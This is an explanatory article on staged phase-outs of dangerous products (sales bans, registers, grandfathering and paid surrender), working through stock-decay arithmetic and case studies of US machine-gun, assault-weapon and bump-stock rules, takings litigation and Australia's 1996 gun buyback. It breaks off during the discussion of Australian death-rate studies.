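# Phasing out a dangerous technology: sales bans, registration and forced surrender, from firearms to AI models

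## How a staged phase-out works

A staged phase-out is a legal programme for taking a dangerous product out of use over several years. The government first forbids new sales. People and firms that already own the product may keep it temporarily, usually if they register it and accept inspection. By a later date, they must hand it in, destroy it or make it harmless. Governments have used all or part of this sequence for firearms, electrical equipment containing toxic oils and telecoms equipment from suppliers they distrust. A legislature could in principle apply it to artificial intelligence, where the product might be a specialised chip or a copy of a trained model.

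A *unit* is a single item that a phase-out counts, registers and removes, such as a gun, a transformer or a chip. The *installed stock* is every unit that owners already have when new sales stop. *Grandfathering* means letting owners keep units they acquired before a deadline, either for some years or permanently. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, found grandfathering across American regulation, in the rules on cars, power plants, drinking water, workplace safety and buildings. Most such rules leave old units alone until they wear out. A staged phase-out also leaves them alone at first, but later sets out to remove them.

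### The stages in order

The legislature has to begin by defining the banned unit. If it lists products by name, officials can apply the ban easily, but manufacturers can evade it almost as easily by changing a detail and renaming the product. A definition based on what the unit can do or which parts it has also covers the altered product. However, it may include units that nobody meant to ban, and lawyers can dispute its wording.

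The next step is the cut-off date, after which nobody may lawfully make, sell or acquire a new unit, so the lawful stock can only shrink.

Owners then register what they have. After the registration deadline, officials can close the register to new units, as the US has done with civilian machine guns. A closed register gives the state a count and a list of addresses. It also simplifies enforcement, because any unit without an entry is illegal, whatever its owner claims about when he bought it. But an owner who expects the state to take his unit in five years has a reason not to register it today, so the state has to offer him something in return, normally the right to keep using it openly until then.

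Owners can keep their units only under certain conditions, which may include secure storage, limits on use, inspections and a ban on transfers. Of these conditions, the ban on transfers shrinks the stock the most, because a unit then leaves lawful use when its owner dies or closes the business. Without the ban, owners could sell or bequeath the unit, and it might circulate for as long as it works.

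When the right to keep a banned unit ends, the law may allow an amnesty period of months or years in which owners can dispose of the unit without facing prosecution. This differs from grandfathering, which lets an owner lawfully keep and use the unit. Most owners under an amnesty hand the unit in. If the law compels them to do so and the state pays them for it, as Australia and New Zealand did with guns, the arrangement is called a paid surrender, or more commonly a buyback. Some laws also accept deactivation, in which a technician permanently disables the dangerous function and the owner keeps the rest. After the amnesty ends, the state can prosecute anyone who still holds a working unit.

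The United States applied several of these steps to underground storage tanks, such as those that hold petrol beneath filling stations. *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber, 2011) recounts that federal rules separated tanks that came into use after 8 May 1986 from older ones, whose owners had until 22 December 1998 to upgrade or close them. A trust fund helped those who could not afford the work, and anyone who kept a substandard tank running past the deadline risked a fine of up to $11,000 a day. Although owners had more than a decade's notice and filling stations cannot easily hide their tanks, the US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2001 that over a quarter of all tanks did not comply with the regulations. It also reported that a number of states were not inspecting tanks as federal rules required.

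### Why legislators choose stages

An immediate ban on possession skips the middle stages and makes every owner's unit illegal on the day it takes effect. If owners obey, the danger falls faster than under any other design. But officials have no register to work from, and owners have had no time to find a replacement.

Permanent grandfathering, at the other extreme, lets owners keep what they have until it wears out or is destroyed by accident. In Huber's example, someone who buys a new lawnmower in the United States can run it for as long as it lasts, however much cleaner later models become. Congress tried something in between with coal-fired power plants in the 1970s. It exempted existing plants from strict emission limits until the owner made a "modification", on the theory that many were close to retirement anyway. Owners chose whether to modify their plants, so they avoided doing it,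 and they litigated for decades over what counted as a modification while the old plants kept running. This is a good reason to end a phase-out on a calendar date, which leaves much less to argue about.

The usual defence of going slowly is that owners relied on the law when they bought the unit, so it seems unfair to change the rules afterwards. Huber is unpersuaded, because taken to its end the argument would forbid any change in the law, and because nobody can say where reliance starts. If a firm that built a factory deserves protection, a firm that had only drawn up plans for one might deserve it too. The reliance argument is more persuasive to legislators than to judges. American owners can also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which obliges the government to pay for property it takes, but courts seldom accept that a regulation amounts to a taking. In one sample that Huber cites, owners won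 9.8% of such claims.

Cost and the lack of substitutes are stronger reasons to stage a phase-out. Building a safety device into a new plant is often cheaper than adding it to an old one, and some replacements take years to produce. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised shipowners' liability for spills at once, and they could buy more insurance within a week to cover it. But the act gave existing tankers a schedule for meeting the new double-hull requirement, which meant work in a shipyard.

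Exempting existing units is also easier politically, because present owners know who they are and can organise, while people who would have bought a unit in ten years' time do not yet know that they have lost anything. Stavins mentions Californian motorists, who in the 1960s successfully fought a requirement to fit emission controls to cars already on the road. Established firms may even welcome strict rules for new equipment, because the rules raise costs for new competitors. Campaigners often accept the exemption because they could not get a law passed without it. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review by Damon, Cole, Ostrom and colleagues that covers cases from common-property regimes to climate negotiations, reaches a similarly mixed verdict: grandfathering removes the incentive to act before the law requires it, but in some settings no other mechanism is possible.

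Huber concludes that politics explains the generosity of most such relief better than fairness or efficiency does. A staged phase-out also uses relief to win support, but the relief has an end date. Owners who accept it can lobby for an extension until then.

### The arithmetic of the stock

Suppose owners hold S₀ units at the cut-off date and lose a constant share d of them each year to breakage, accident and voluntary disposal. After t years the stock is

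S(t) = S₀(1 − d)^t

If a stock of 100,000 units shrinks by 3% a year, about 73,700 remain after ten years and about 54,400 after twenty. The stock takes about 23 years to halve.

The danger depends on how long units stay in circulation as well as on how many there are. A convenient measure of both is the unit-year, one unit in an owner's hands for one year. The area under the curve of S(t) gives the total over T years:

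U(T) = S₀[1 − (1 − d)^T] / [−ln(1 − d)]

For the example this comes to about 1.5 million unit-years over two decades.

Now suppose the state requires owners to surrender their units in year 5, when ordinary losses have cut the stock to about 85,900. The compliance rate is the number of units that owners register or surrender, divided by the estimated number they were required to register or surrender. At 80% compliance, about 17,200 units remain right after the surrender. Ordinary losses alone would take about 58 years to reduce the stock to that level. Exposure over the twenty years falls from about 1.5 million unit-years to about 0.67 million.

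| Design | Left just after surrender | Left after 20 years | Unit-years over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent grandfathering | no surrender | 54,400 | 1.50 million |
| Surrender in year 5, 80% comply | 17,200 | 10,900 | 0.67 million |
| Immediate ban, 80% comply | 20,000 | 10,900 | 0.30 million |
| Immediate ban, 50% comply | 50,000 | 27,200 | 0.75 million |
| 20% buying rush, permanent grandfathering | no surrender | 65,300 | 1.80 million |
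| 20% buying rush, surrender in year 5, 80% comply | 20,600 | 13,100 | 0.80 million |

Under the staged design, over two-thirds of the remaining exposure builds up in the five years before anyone hands in a unit. Moving the surrender from year 5 to year 3 would cut the total to about 0.53 million unit-years, while raising compliance from 80% to 90% would cut it only to 0.57 million. An immediate ban leaves less exposure than the staged design if at least about 55% of owners obey it. The case for stages therefore depends on whether time, registration and perhaps payment persuade a great many owners who would have ignored a sudden ban.

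### The rush before the cut-off

Owners and dealers usually learn of a ban before it takes effect, and some of them stock up. If this rush adds 20% to the stock, every later total is also 20% higher. Ordinary losses take six years to bring the stock back down to 100,000, so at the surrender in year 5 owners still hold about 103,000 units, more than before the rush. To leave the same 17,200 units as it would have without the rush, the state needs 83% compliance instead of 80%. If compliance stays at 80% and the state pays for surrendered units, it has to buy about 82,400 instead of 68,700.

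*Anticipation and environmental regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) documents a spike in US heavy-truck sales just before a stricter emission standard took effect in 2007. Sales then fell by a matching amount, which suggests that buyers had mostly moved purchases forward. Under a sales ban, there are no lawful sales after the cut-off to offset the rush, so each extra unit sold beforehand adds to the total stock. Buyers also have a stronger reason to rush before a ban, because they stand to lose any chance to buy, whereas the truck buyers only faced a higher price.

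A government can prevent much of this by choosing the cut-off date well. Nash, in *Allocation and Uncertainty*, argues that governments that hand out rights according to past behaviour should count only behaviour from before they announced the plan. For a phase-out, that means a cut-off date no later than the announcement. Keeping the plan secret until then helps only partly, because people can guess that it is coming. In *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, Costello and Grainger model firms that expect a future market in pollution or fishing rights, with the rights allocated in proportion to past output. The firms overproduce in advance, and the result can be much worse than having no regulation at all. Their model covers output, not possession, but people have a similar incentive to acquire units if they think that owning one now will earn them the right to keep it later.

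### Why old units last longer

The formula treats the loss rate as fixed, but it depends on when owners decide a unit is no longer worth keeping. For example, the owner of a car that needs repair will scrap it if the repair costs more than the difference between the car's value in working order and its scrap value. If regulation makes new cars more expensive, some buyers turn to used ones, and used-car prices rise. More repairs are then worth paying for, so fewer cars are scrapped. A rule that applies only to new cars can therefore lower the loss rate of old ones.

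Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who in 1982 estimated it for the American emission standards that applied to new cars from 1981. According to Stavins, he calculated that the standards cut new-car sales by between 2% and 5% over five years. Owners scrapped fewer old cars, so carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years and hydrocarbon emissions by up to 2%, while nitrogen oxide emissions fell throughout. But by 1990, carbon monoxide emissions would be 4.5% below the level without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions 15% below. Most of these figures are projections from estimated elasticities. Gruenspecht also modelled a $250 bounty for scrapping fifteen-year-old cars, which performed better than either the standards or no standards. The bounty was an early, small-scale version of paid surrender, since it targeted cars already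 in use.

Stavins (2006), in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, concludes that stricter rules for newer units slow the replacement of old ones, and can sometimes leave more pollution than no rule at all. The evidence for slower replacement is stronger than the evidence for more pollution. Among the power-plant studies he surveys, Maloney and Brady (1988) found both effects. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) found that regulation had raised the age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly could not detect an effect of plant age on emissions. One possible reason is that new plants of that period were not much more efficient than old ones. Stavins expects the problem to be worst where units last a long time and each new generation is much cleaner than the last.

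Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, measured how strongly scrapping responds to used-car prices. They matched US vehicle registrations to trade valuations of used cars, mainly for 1999 to 2009, and treated a car as scrapped when it dropped out of the registrations from one year to the next. Because things like mechanics' wages affect both used-car prices and scrap rates, they used changes in petrol prices to isolate price changes that came from demand alone. When petrol prices rise, economical used cars gain value relative to less economical ones. A rise of $1 a gallon increased the value of the most economical quarter of models by about $1,400 relative to the least economical quarter. The method assumes that petrol prices affect the decision to mend or scrap a car only through its resale value, which seems reasonable because a mechanic or a towing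 company often makes that decision.

Jacobsen and van Benthem found that a 1% rise in a used car's value lowers its scrap rate by about 0.7%. The estimate changed little when they excluded luxury models or the financial crisis. They then used it to simulate tighter American fuel-economy standards up to 2025, and found that 13% to 16% of the expected petrol savings disappeared because people kept old cars longer. This second result was more sensitive to their assumptions. The loss fell below 7% when they assumed that buyers were less willing to choose an old car over a new one, and rose above 21% when they assumed higher petrol prices.

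Cars are a poor stand-in for guns or chips, but the estimate gives a rough sense of the size of the problem. If a sales ban doubles the value of an old unit and owners respond as car owners do, the loss rate in the worked example drops from 3% to about 1.8%. About 68,900 units then remain after twenty years, compared with 54,400 at the fixed 3% rate, and the stock takes 37 years to halve. A believable surrender date lowers the value of an old unit, since a unit its owner must give up in five years is worth five years' use plus whatever the state will pay for it.

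The same car data show that a constant loss rate is only a rough approximation. Each year, owners scrapped 1.6% of two-year-old cars and over 14% of nineteen-year-old ones. At the actual rates for each age, about 81 of every 100 one-year-old cars survive nine more years and about 31 survive eighteen. A constant rate with the same end point would have left only 56 after nine years. If the units in use are young when sales stop, the formula therefore understates how many will remain during the first decade, and an early surrender is worth more than the table suggests.

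### Three questions for every case

The worked example assumed a known stock of 100,000 units, but governments often have only an estimate. If owners hand in 80,000 units, compliance is 80% when the true stock was 100,000 and 50% when it was 160,000. A high reported compliance rate may therefore mean only that officials underestimated the stock.

The storage tanks show that a deadline and a heavy fine do not guarantee compliance, even for large fixed objects owned by businesses. Regulators also have to track compliance at each stage, because owners who register a unit may still refuse to surrender it, and those who never registered will be much harder to find.

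A fall in unit-years may not bring an equal fall in danger, because unit-years weight every unit equally and the owners who keep theirs may well be the ones who worry the police most. If the 20% of units that owners keep account for 60% of the harm, a surrender with 80% compliance removes at most 40% of it. It removes less if owners replace what they surrendered with something equally dangerous that the definition doesn't cover.

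## The United States: registered machine guns, assault weapons and bump stocks

American governments have restricted machine guns, assault weapons and bump stocks without compensating owners. In 1986 Congress barred civilians from acquiring new machine guns but let owners keep the ones they had. Several states later let owners keep their assault weapons (broadly, semi-automatic guns with military-style features) if they registered them. In 2018 a federal agency gave owners of bump stocks, accessories that make a rifle fire faster, 90 days to get rid of them. The machine-gun register has lasted, but most assault-weapon owners seem to have ignored the state registers, and the Supreme Court struck down the bump-stock rule.

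### Machine guns: a register closed in 1986

Congress started the machine-gun register half a century before closing it. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* (2007) traces the register to the National Firearms Act of June 1934, which Congress passed to limit machine guns, silencers and other weapons that criminals had often used during Prohibition. According to *National Firearms Act*, by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the law taxed the making and transfer of these weapons, separately taxed firms that dealt in them, and required owners to register them with the Treasury. The transfer tax was $200, roughly the price of a new submachine gun at the time. ATF now keeps the register.

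In 1968 the Supreme Court found that the registration scheme conflicted with the constitutional protection against self-incrimination, because an owner who registered an illegal gun was in effect confessing to a crime. Congress amended the law that year and, as ATF's *Registration of NFA Firearms* notes, gave owners a 30-day amnesty in which to register. After the amnesty, people who held unregistered machine guns could not make them legal, though manufacturers and importers could still register new ones.

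Congress closed that route for civilian guns in the Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986. According to ATF, the act prohibited the transfer or possession of machine guns, except for government agencies and for guns lawfully held before 19 May 1986. Owners of those older guns, which dealers and collectors call transferable machine guns, could keep them for life and sell them.

Anyone who wants to buy a registered machine gun from another owner today must apply to ATF and wait for approval before taking it home. The buyer supplies fingerprints and a photograph, passes an FBI background check and pays a $200 tax, as Shooting Illustrated's *Old Dominion Leads Country in Machine Gun Ownership* explains. ATF then changes the name on the register. Each entry gives the gun's make, model and serial number, and the name and address of the person entitled to have it. The Justice Department Office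 of the Inspector General found that entries for guns registered since 1983 also list every transfer. A police officer who finds someone with a machine gun can therefore check whether it is registered to that person, who has committed a crime if it is not.

ATF's *Firearms Commerce in the United States* (2024) lists 782,958 registered machine guns as of May 2024. This total includes guns held by police forces and licensed dealers, who can still acquire new ones, so it is wrong to quote it, as writers often do, as the number in civilian hands. The total grew by more than a fifth from about 638,000 in February 2018, although the civilian part of the register was closed. It also includes 26,469 machine guns in the District of Columbia, which bans private ownership of them.

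The number that civilians can buy is far smaller. Small Arms Review's *182,619* reports that ATF staff counted that many transferable guns after an audit in November 2007. The magazine, which covers the machine-gun trade, puts the number at about 250,000 in May 1986. If both figures are right, the stock shrank by about 1.5% a year and would take about 47 years to halve at that rate. But the 1986 figure is an estimate, and part of the drop may come from corrections to the records. Brown, who writes for the same magazine, concedes that the register "has some problems".

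One would expect a slow decline when owners can sell or bequeath their guns and high prices make almost any repair worthwhile. ATF said in 2018 that the value of transferable guns had risen steadily since the freeze, and common models now sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The owner of a gun worth that much will store it carefully and is unlikely to sell it illegally to a stranger. He has also passed a background check, and if the gun turns up at a crime scene, the police can trace it to him through the register.

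The Truth About Guns, a website for gun owners, claims that registered machine guns have "virtually never been used in the commission of a crime". The claim is plausible, but it comes from opponents of the freeze, and it doesn't show that the register prevents crime. Wealthy collectors with clean records might commit few crimes with machine guns under any rules. The register also doesn't cover guns that criminals convert to automatic fire with cheap illegal parts.

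High prices also created a market for substitutes. ATF wrote in the preamble to its bump-stock rule, *Bump-Stock-Type Devices* (2018), that the high price of automatic weapons had led inventors to develop triggers and other devices that imitate automatic fire without meeting the legal definition of a machine gun. In 1988, two years after the freeze, makers began asking ATF to classify such devices.

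### Assault weapons: new registers with no list to start from

The federal assault-weapons ban of 1994 had no register. Congress prohibited the manufacture of certain semi-automatic weapons and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds, but owners could keep and sell existing weapons and magazines. The ban expired in September 2004.

Manufacturers and dealers had months of warning while Congress debated the bill. Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper, criminologists who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, found that prices of the affected guns and magazines rose by more than half during 1993 and 1994. Manufacturers responded by making more than a year's extra supply in 1994. After the ban took effect, prices fell nearly to their old level and stayed there for at least two years, because dealers had so much stock made before the ban, which they could still legally sell.

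The supply of magazines was larger still. Importers could bring in foreign magazines made before the cut-off, and they brought in nearly five million between the start of the ban and 2000. Koper found in 2004 that criminals' use of large magazines had not clearly fallen, and attributed this to the immense stock of exempted magazines. Magazines seldom carry serial numbers, so the police could rarely tell old ones from new ones, which made the cut-off hard to enforce.

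New York, Connecticut and Illinois later tried to avoid this by passing laws that required owners to register the guns they kept. All three states started without a list of who owned which guns.

A January 2013 law in New York gave owners of assault weapons until April 2014 to register them. State police figures made public in 2015 showed that about 24,000 people had registered about 44,500 weapons. The usual estimate is that there are about one million such weapons in the state, which would put compliance at around 4%. That estimate came from the gun industry and gun owners' groups and was not a count. If the true number was 300,000, compliance was about 15%.

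A 2013 Connecticut law gave owners of assault weapons until the end of that year to register them, and they registered about 50,000. Press estimates of the number left unregistered ranged from just over 50,000 to 350,000, which implies a compliance rate between about 12% and 50%.

Illinois gave owners until 1 January 2024 to declare guns covered by its law, and by then about 29,000 people had declared around 69,000. Newspapers compared those 29,000 people with the state's 2.4 million licensed gun owners and reported that 1.2% had complied, but most licence holders may own nothing that the law covers. The compliance rate among owners of covered weapons would be about 6% if one licence holder in five had such a weapon, and about 24% if one in twenty did. The state has no count of covered weapons, so the actual rate is unknown.

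| State | Registered by about the deadline | Estimate of those who should have registered | Implied compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 44,500 guns | 1 million guns (industry and owners' groups) | about 4%, higher if the estimate is too high |
| Connecticut | 50,000 guns | 100,000 to 400,000 guns (press estimates) | about 12% to 50% |
| Illinois | 29,000 people | no reliable estimate | unknown |

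Although the rates are uncertain, even the highest is low for a step that required little of owners and let them keep the gun. Some owners may not have known about the law or may have thought it did not cover their rifle. Others complied without registering, by selling the gun in another state or altering it so that it no longer met the definition. But many owners feared that registration would lead to confiscation, and a state that plans to require surrender later cannot honestly tell them it won't.

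### Bump stocks: ninety days to destroy or surrender

A bump stock replaces the part of a semi-automatic rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rest of the rifle slide back and forth. The shooter keeps his trigger finger still on a ledge and pushes the barrel forward with his other hand. Recoil drives the rifle back and releases the trigger, then the forward pressure bumps the trigger against his finger again and fires the next shot. This can let him approach the firing rate of some machine guns.

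ATF decided in 2006 that a bump stock with an internal spring was a machine gun. Between 2008 and 2017 it decided that bump stocks without a spring were not, so makers sold them without serial numbers and buyers needed no background check. On 1 October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles fitted with bump stocks to kill 58 people at a concert and wound about 500.

Members of Congress proposed bans on bump stocks within days, but none passed. In February 2018 President Trump told the Justice Department to propose a rule instead. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, warned that ATF had no power to impose one and that manufacturers would win in court. ATF published the final rule on 26 December 2018 and gave owners until 26 March 2019 to destroy their devices or leave them at an ATF office.

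ATF banned bump stocks by reinterpreting the word "machinegun" in existing law to include them, rather than by writing a new prohibition. This brought them under the 1986 freeze, which protects only guns that owners lawfully held before May 1986. Nobody had made bump stocks by then, and ATF said that the statute gave it no general power to grant exemptions, so it could offer owners neither registration nor grandfathering. In *Department of Justice Announces Bump-Stock-Type Devices Final Rule* (2018), the Justice Department told owners that they would receive no compensation.

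Nobody knew how many bump stocks there were. ATF estimated between 280,000 and 520,000 from little data. For the low figure, it assumed that sales in each of the eight years from 2010 to 2017 matched the 35,000 sold in 2010, its only data point. For the high figure, which it preferred, it estimated sales of about 75,000 a year from 2012. It had sales figures reported by a handful of retailers and knew of four large ones. It assumed that a third of the remaining 2,270 retailers sold 60 devices a year and the rest sold eight. The retailers assumed to sell 60 a year accounted for more than half of the 75,000.

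Owners turned in very few bump stocks to ATF. The Washington Times (2019) obtained Justice Department records showing that people had abandoned 582 to the agency by 4 April 2019. ATF held another 98 as evidence, from owners who wanted them back if a court blocked the ban. Together, the 680 devices were between 0.1% and 0.3% of the estimated total.

That percentage is not the compliance rate, because owners could also obey by smashing the device at home or handing it to the local police, and ATF had no way to count those. The largest recorded disposal came from RW Arms, a Texas seller, which had more than 73,000 devices destroyed under the supervision of federal agents, according to The Washington Times. *Bump stocks are turned in or destroyed as ban takes effect* (Pane, 2019) put the company's remaining stock at about 60,000. Adding the larger figure to the ATF hand-ins and about 1,000 devices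 that Washington State bought gives roughly 75,000 known disposals, or between 14% and 27% of the estimated stock. Nearly all were unsold goods. The fate of the several hundred thousand that private owners are thought to have held is unknown.

Washington State's small programme was the only part of this episode that paid owners. The state set aside $150,000 and offered $150 for each device, the Press Herald reported, and the money ran out within weeks. Owners there handed in about 1,000 devices, compared with 680 surrendered to ATF without payment across the whole country. The comparison is rough, since owners elsewhere may have destroyed theirs at home, but it suggests that some people who would not travel to an ATF office for nothing will hand in a device for roughly its purchase price.

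RW Arms had also tried to profit from the deadline. The Trace, a news site that covers guns, reported that the company used a countdown clock on its website to urge customers to buy before the ban. Buyers would have to destroy their devices within months unless they ignored the rule or a court overturned it. The company's large leftover stock suggests that demand was limited.

Gun-rights groups encouraged owners to wait for the courts to rule. Owners who disobeyed the ban faced up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, but ATF had no list of owners. The Washington Times did not find a federal prosecution until September 2019, six months after the deadline, and officials believed it was the first.

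### Why the rule fell

Michael Cargill, a gun-shop owner in Texas, surrendered two bump stocks under protest and sued. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three in *Garland v. Cargill*. The Court based its decision on the statute's definition of a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger".

Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, held that a rifle with a bump stock fails both tests. He reasoned that the trigger still has to reset between shots and performs a new function each time it moves, so a bump stock only shortens the interval between shots. ATF had argued that the shooter pulls the trigger once and the recoil then keeps the rifle firing. Thomas answered that a shooter can also bump-fire an ordinary semi-automatic rifle without a bump stock, and that ATF did not call such a rifle a machine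 gun. He also held that the firing was not automatic, because the shooter has to keep pushing the rifle forward with his other hand.

The government also argued that this reading would let people evade the machine-gun ban with a simple accessory. Thomas replied that the ban was far from useless because it still covered ordinary machine guns. Three justices dissented, arguing that a shooter who pulls the trigger once, keeps his finger still and gets a stream of bullets has done what Congress meant to restrict.

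The majority and the dissent differed over the kind of definition Congress had written. A definition based on rate of fire would have covered bump stocks, but Congress described a mechanism, and inventors found another with nearly the same effect. After telling makers on more than ten occasions that bump stocks were legal, ATF tried to close the gap by reading the statute more broadly. The Court did not find a constitutional right to bump stocks, so Congress could still ban them. Eleven states had already done so by the time of the 2018 rule, and Cargill's victory did not affect state bans.

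Owners who destroyed their bump stocks in 2019 lost property that retailed for about $100 to $425 apiece, while those who hid theirs and avoided prosecution still had them when the Court struck down the rule. That outcome gives owners a good reason to delay complying the next time an agency orders a surrender on disputed legal authority.

### Whether the state must pay

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. Courts distinguish a physical taking, in which the government seizes property or takes it over, from a regulatory taking, in which the owner keeps the property but the government restricts its use so severely that the effect is similar. A compulsory surrender looks like a physical taking, but courts had long allowed governments to ban dangerous goods without compensating owners under the police power, a government's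 general authority to protect health and safety.

ATF relied on this tradition in 2018. It cited *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), in which a brewer lost his business to a state ban on alcohol, and *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which Virginia had ordered owners to destroy red cedars that carried a disease of apple trees. The Supreme Court did not require payment in either case. ATF also cited two machine-gun cases. A court in the District of Columbia held in 1979 that a local law requiring owners to dispose of their machine guns was not a taking. In 2008 the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government, rejected a claim from the inventor of the spring-loaded bump stock, partly because he had chosen to enter a heavily regulated business.

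Bump-stock owners lost at first too. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed their case, relying mainly on the police power. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court above it, affirmed the dismissal on a different ground (Justia). It reasoned that federal law had prohibited new machine guns since 1986, so if a bump stock was a machine gun, its owner had never had a right to keep it and the government owed no compensation. The owners had conceded that bump stocks were machine guns by accepting the rule as valid while they pursued compensation (FindLaw). A companion case brought by The Modern Sportsman, a gun retailer, failed for the same reason, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

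*Cargill* removed the basis for those decisions. If bump stocks were never machine guns, their owners had ordinary property rights in them. The Court of Federal Claims reopened the *Modern Sportsman* case (*Allegation that govt ordered destruction of bump stocks pleaded physical takings claim*, 2025).

While the rule stood, the government argued that owners had no property right in contraband. Since the Court struck the rule down, the government has argued that an act outside an agency's authority cannot be a taking. These arguments are awkward together because, if both were correct, owners could not recover the value of their property whether or not the order to destroy it was lawful. An opinion from the Northern District of Texas in a parallel case, *Lane v. United States*, sets out the second argument, along with the government's claim that the rule only interpreted existing law and so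 took nothing from anyone. The government also made a police power argument in that case but then withdrew it.

The Court of Federal Claims has not accepted this so far. In May 2025 it refused to dismiss the takings claim but dismissed a second claim, for illegal exaction, which covers money the government has wrongly made someone pay (Midpage, *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*). In its latest ruling, dated 5 June 2026, the court let Slide Fire, a bump stock maker that had closed, pursue claims for a taking of its bump stocks and a regulatory taking of its intellectual property (Court of Federal Claims, 2026). It rejected a claim for illegal exaction of the devices' value but allowed one for the cost of destroying them.

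Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law could give a remedy, so neither awarded any money. If owners do win, total compensation should be modest, since ATF estimated that the public had spent $102.5 million on the devices. Because the rulings concern an order that ATF had no power to give, they leave open whether a legislature that validly bans possession must pay owners.

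A dispute over gun magazines in California raises that question more directly. In 2016 Californian voters banned the possession of magazines that hold more than ten rounds, including those people already owned. RWG Law's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Ban on Large-Capacity Firearm Magazines* (2021) lists the owners' options: sell them, send them out of state, hand them to the police or modify them to hold ten rounds. In *Duncan v. Bonta* (2025), a majority of an eleven-judge Ninth Circuit panel held that the ban is compatible with the Second Amendment right to bear arms. The owners then petitioned the Supreme Court, asking in their second question whether a law that dispossesses people of lawfully acquired property without compensation violates the Takings Clause. SCOTUSblog's *Duncan v. Bonta* shows ten postponements of the justices' decision on whether to hear the case.

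Until the Supreme Court answers that question, older precedents favor a legislature that orders owners to surrender a product without compensation. Its position is stronger if the product was already restricted when owners bought it, because courts can then say that buyers accepted the risk, and weaker if people bought it freely only a few years before the ban. Paying owners, as Australia and New Zealand did, would largely avoid the dispute.

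### What made the machine-gun register different

By 1986, owners had been registering machine guns for 52 years. ATF already had the names and serial numbers, so Congress could close the register without asking any law-abiding owner to come forward. New York, Connecticut and Illinois had to start registering assault weapons at the same time as they restricted them, when owners were most suspicious of both measures. ATF had no register of bump stocks and no legal means of creating one.

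The register was also easier to run because it covered few guns, and those were expensive. The $200 tax had kept ownership small since 1934. After the freeze, registration itself became valuable because an unregistered machine gun is contraband and cannot be sold legally, so owners had a financial reason to keep their papers in order. Registering an AR-15 in Connecticut only gave its owner permission to keep a common rifle, which he could probably keep undetected anyway.

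Even the machine-gun register has only limited the stock. The 2007 audit found almost three-quarters of the number estimated for 1986 still in circulation, and Congress has never set a deadline for owners to surrender them. Nobody has tested whether owners who registered their guns on the understanding that they could keep them would hand them over.

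## Australia and New Zealand: compulsory gun surrender with payment

Australia in 1996 and New Zealand in 2019 ordered owners to hand in legally bought guns in return for payment. Each government decided to ban a class of rapid-fire guns within weeks of a mass shooting, skipping most of the middle stages of a phase-out. Ordinary owners then had about a year in Australia and six months in New Zealand to dispose of them. Australia collected about 650,000 guns and New Zealand about 60,000, whereas American owners, who were offered no money, handed federal agents only 680 bump stocks. In November 2026 the Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) began paying for guns again, mainly to enforce a new limit on how many a person may own.

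### Australia after Port Arthur

In April 1996 a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australian states write their own gun laws, so the federal government needed all of them to act. According to The Daily Aus' *NSW becomes first state to roll out gun buyback scheme* (2026), they reached a National Firearms Agreement within 12 days of the shooting. The agreement banned most private owners from keeping semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns, with exceptions for some farmers and professional shooters. It also required every owner to hold a licence and register each gun.

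Owners had until the end of September 1997 to hand in banned guns. The government paid them according to a list that set prices by make and type. The cost was about A$300 million, or about A$460 a gun. The federal government covered it by raising the Medicare levy, an income-based charge that helps fund public health care, by 0.2 percentage points for one year. Paying owners also kept the scheme consistent with the Australian constitution, which obliges the federal government to give "just terms" for property it acquires.

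The 650,000 guns were roughly a fifth of all guns in Australia, if the common estimate of 3.2 million is right. Their share of the banned guns is much less certain. New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania did not register rifles and shotguns before 1996, so officials did not know how many banned guns there were. In 2017 the government believed that up to 260,000 illicit guns were in circulation, according to The Straits Times' *Over 6,000 guns given up in Aussie state*. If all of them were banned guns that owners had kept in 1997, then owners surrendered about 70% of the banned guns. But the 260,000 also includes guns smuggled in since then and unregistered handguns and ordinary rifles, and any estimate of hidden guns may be far too low.

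In a 2003 review, Peter Reuter and Jenny Mouzos called the scheme a massive buyback of low-risk guns. Australian criminals had seldom used semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and the agreement did not cover handguns, which were the subject of a smaller buyback in 2003. The scheme's defenders can reply that it was aimed at massacres, in which rate of fire matters more than in ordinary murders.

### Whether fewer people died

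Gun deaths in Australia, most of them suicides, had been falling since about 1980, so a lower number after 1996 proves little. Researchers have tried to work out whether deaths fell faster than they would have without the agreement. The studies assess the whole agreement, including licensing and registration, because every state introduced these at about the same time as the surrender.

Simon Chapman, a public-health researcher who had campaigned for tighter gun laws, published the best-known study with colleagues in 2006. They found that the rate of gun deaths fell by about 3% a year from 1979 to 1996, before the reforms, and by about 6% a year from 1997 to 2003. The decline clearly sped up for gun suicides. The change for gun homicides was similar in size but could have been chance, because Australia had only about 90 a year before the reforms. Chapman's team found no sign that people had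 switched to other methods of killing themselves or others.

When the team extended the data to 2013, the result became harder to interpret. Gun deaths had fallen by 3% a year before the reforms and by 4.9% a year after them. But suicides and homicides without guns, which had been rising by 2.1% a year, fell by 1.4% a year after the reforms, a larger change than the one in gun deaths. Something unrelated to guns, such as better suicide prevention, might have lowered both, and the team concluded in 2016 that it could not attribute the faster fall in gun deaths to the law.

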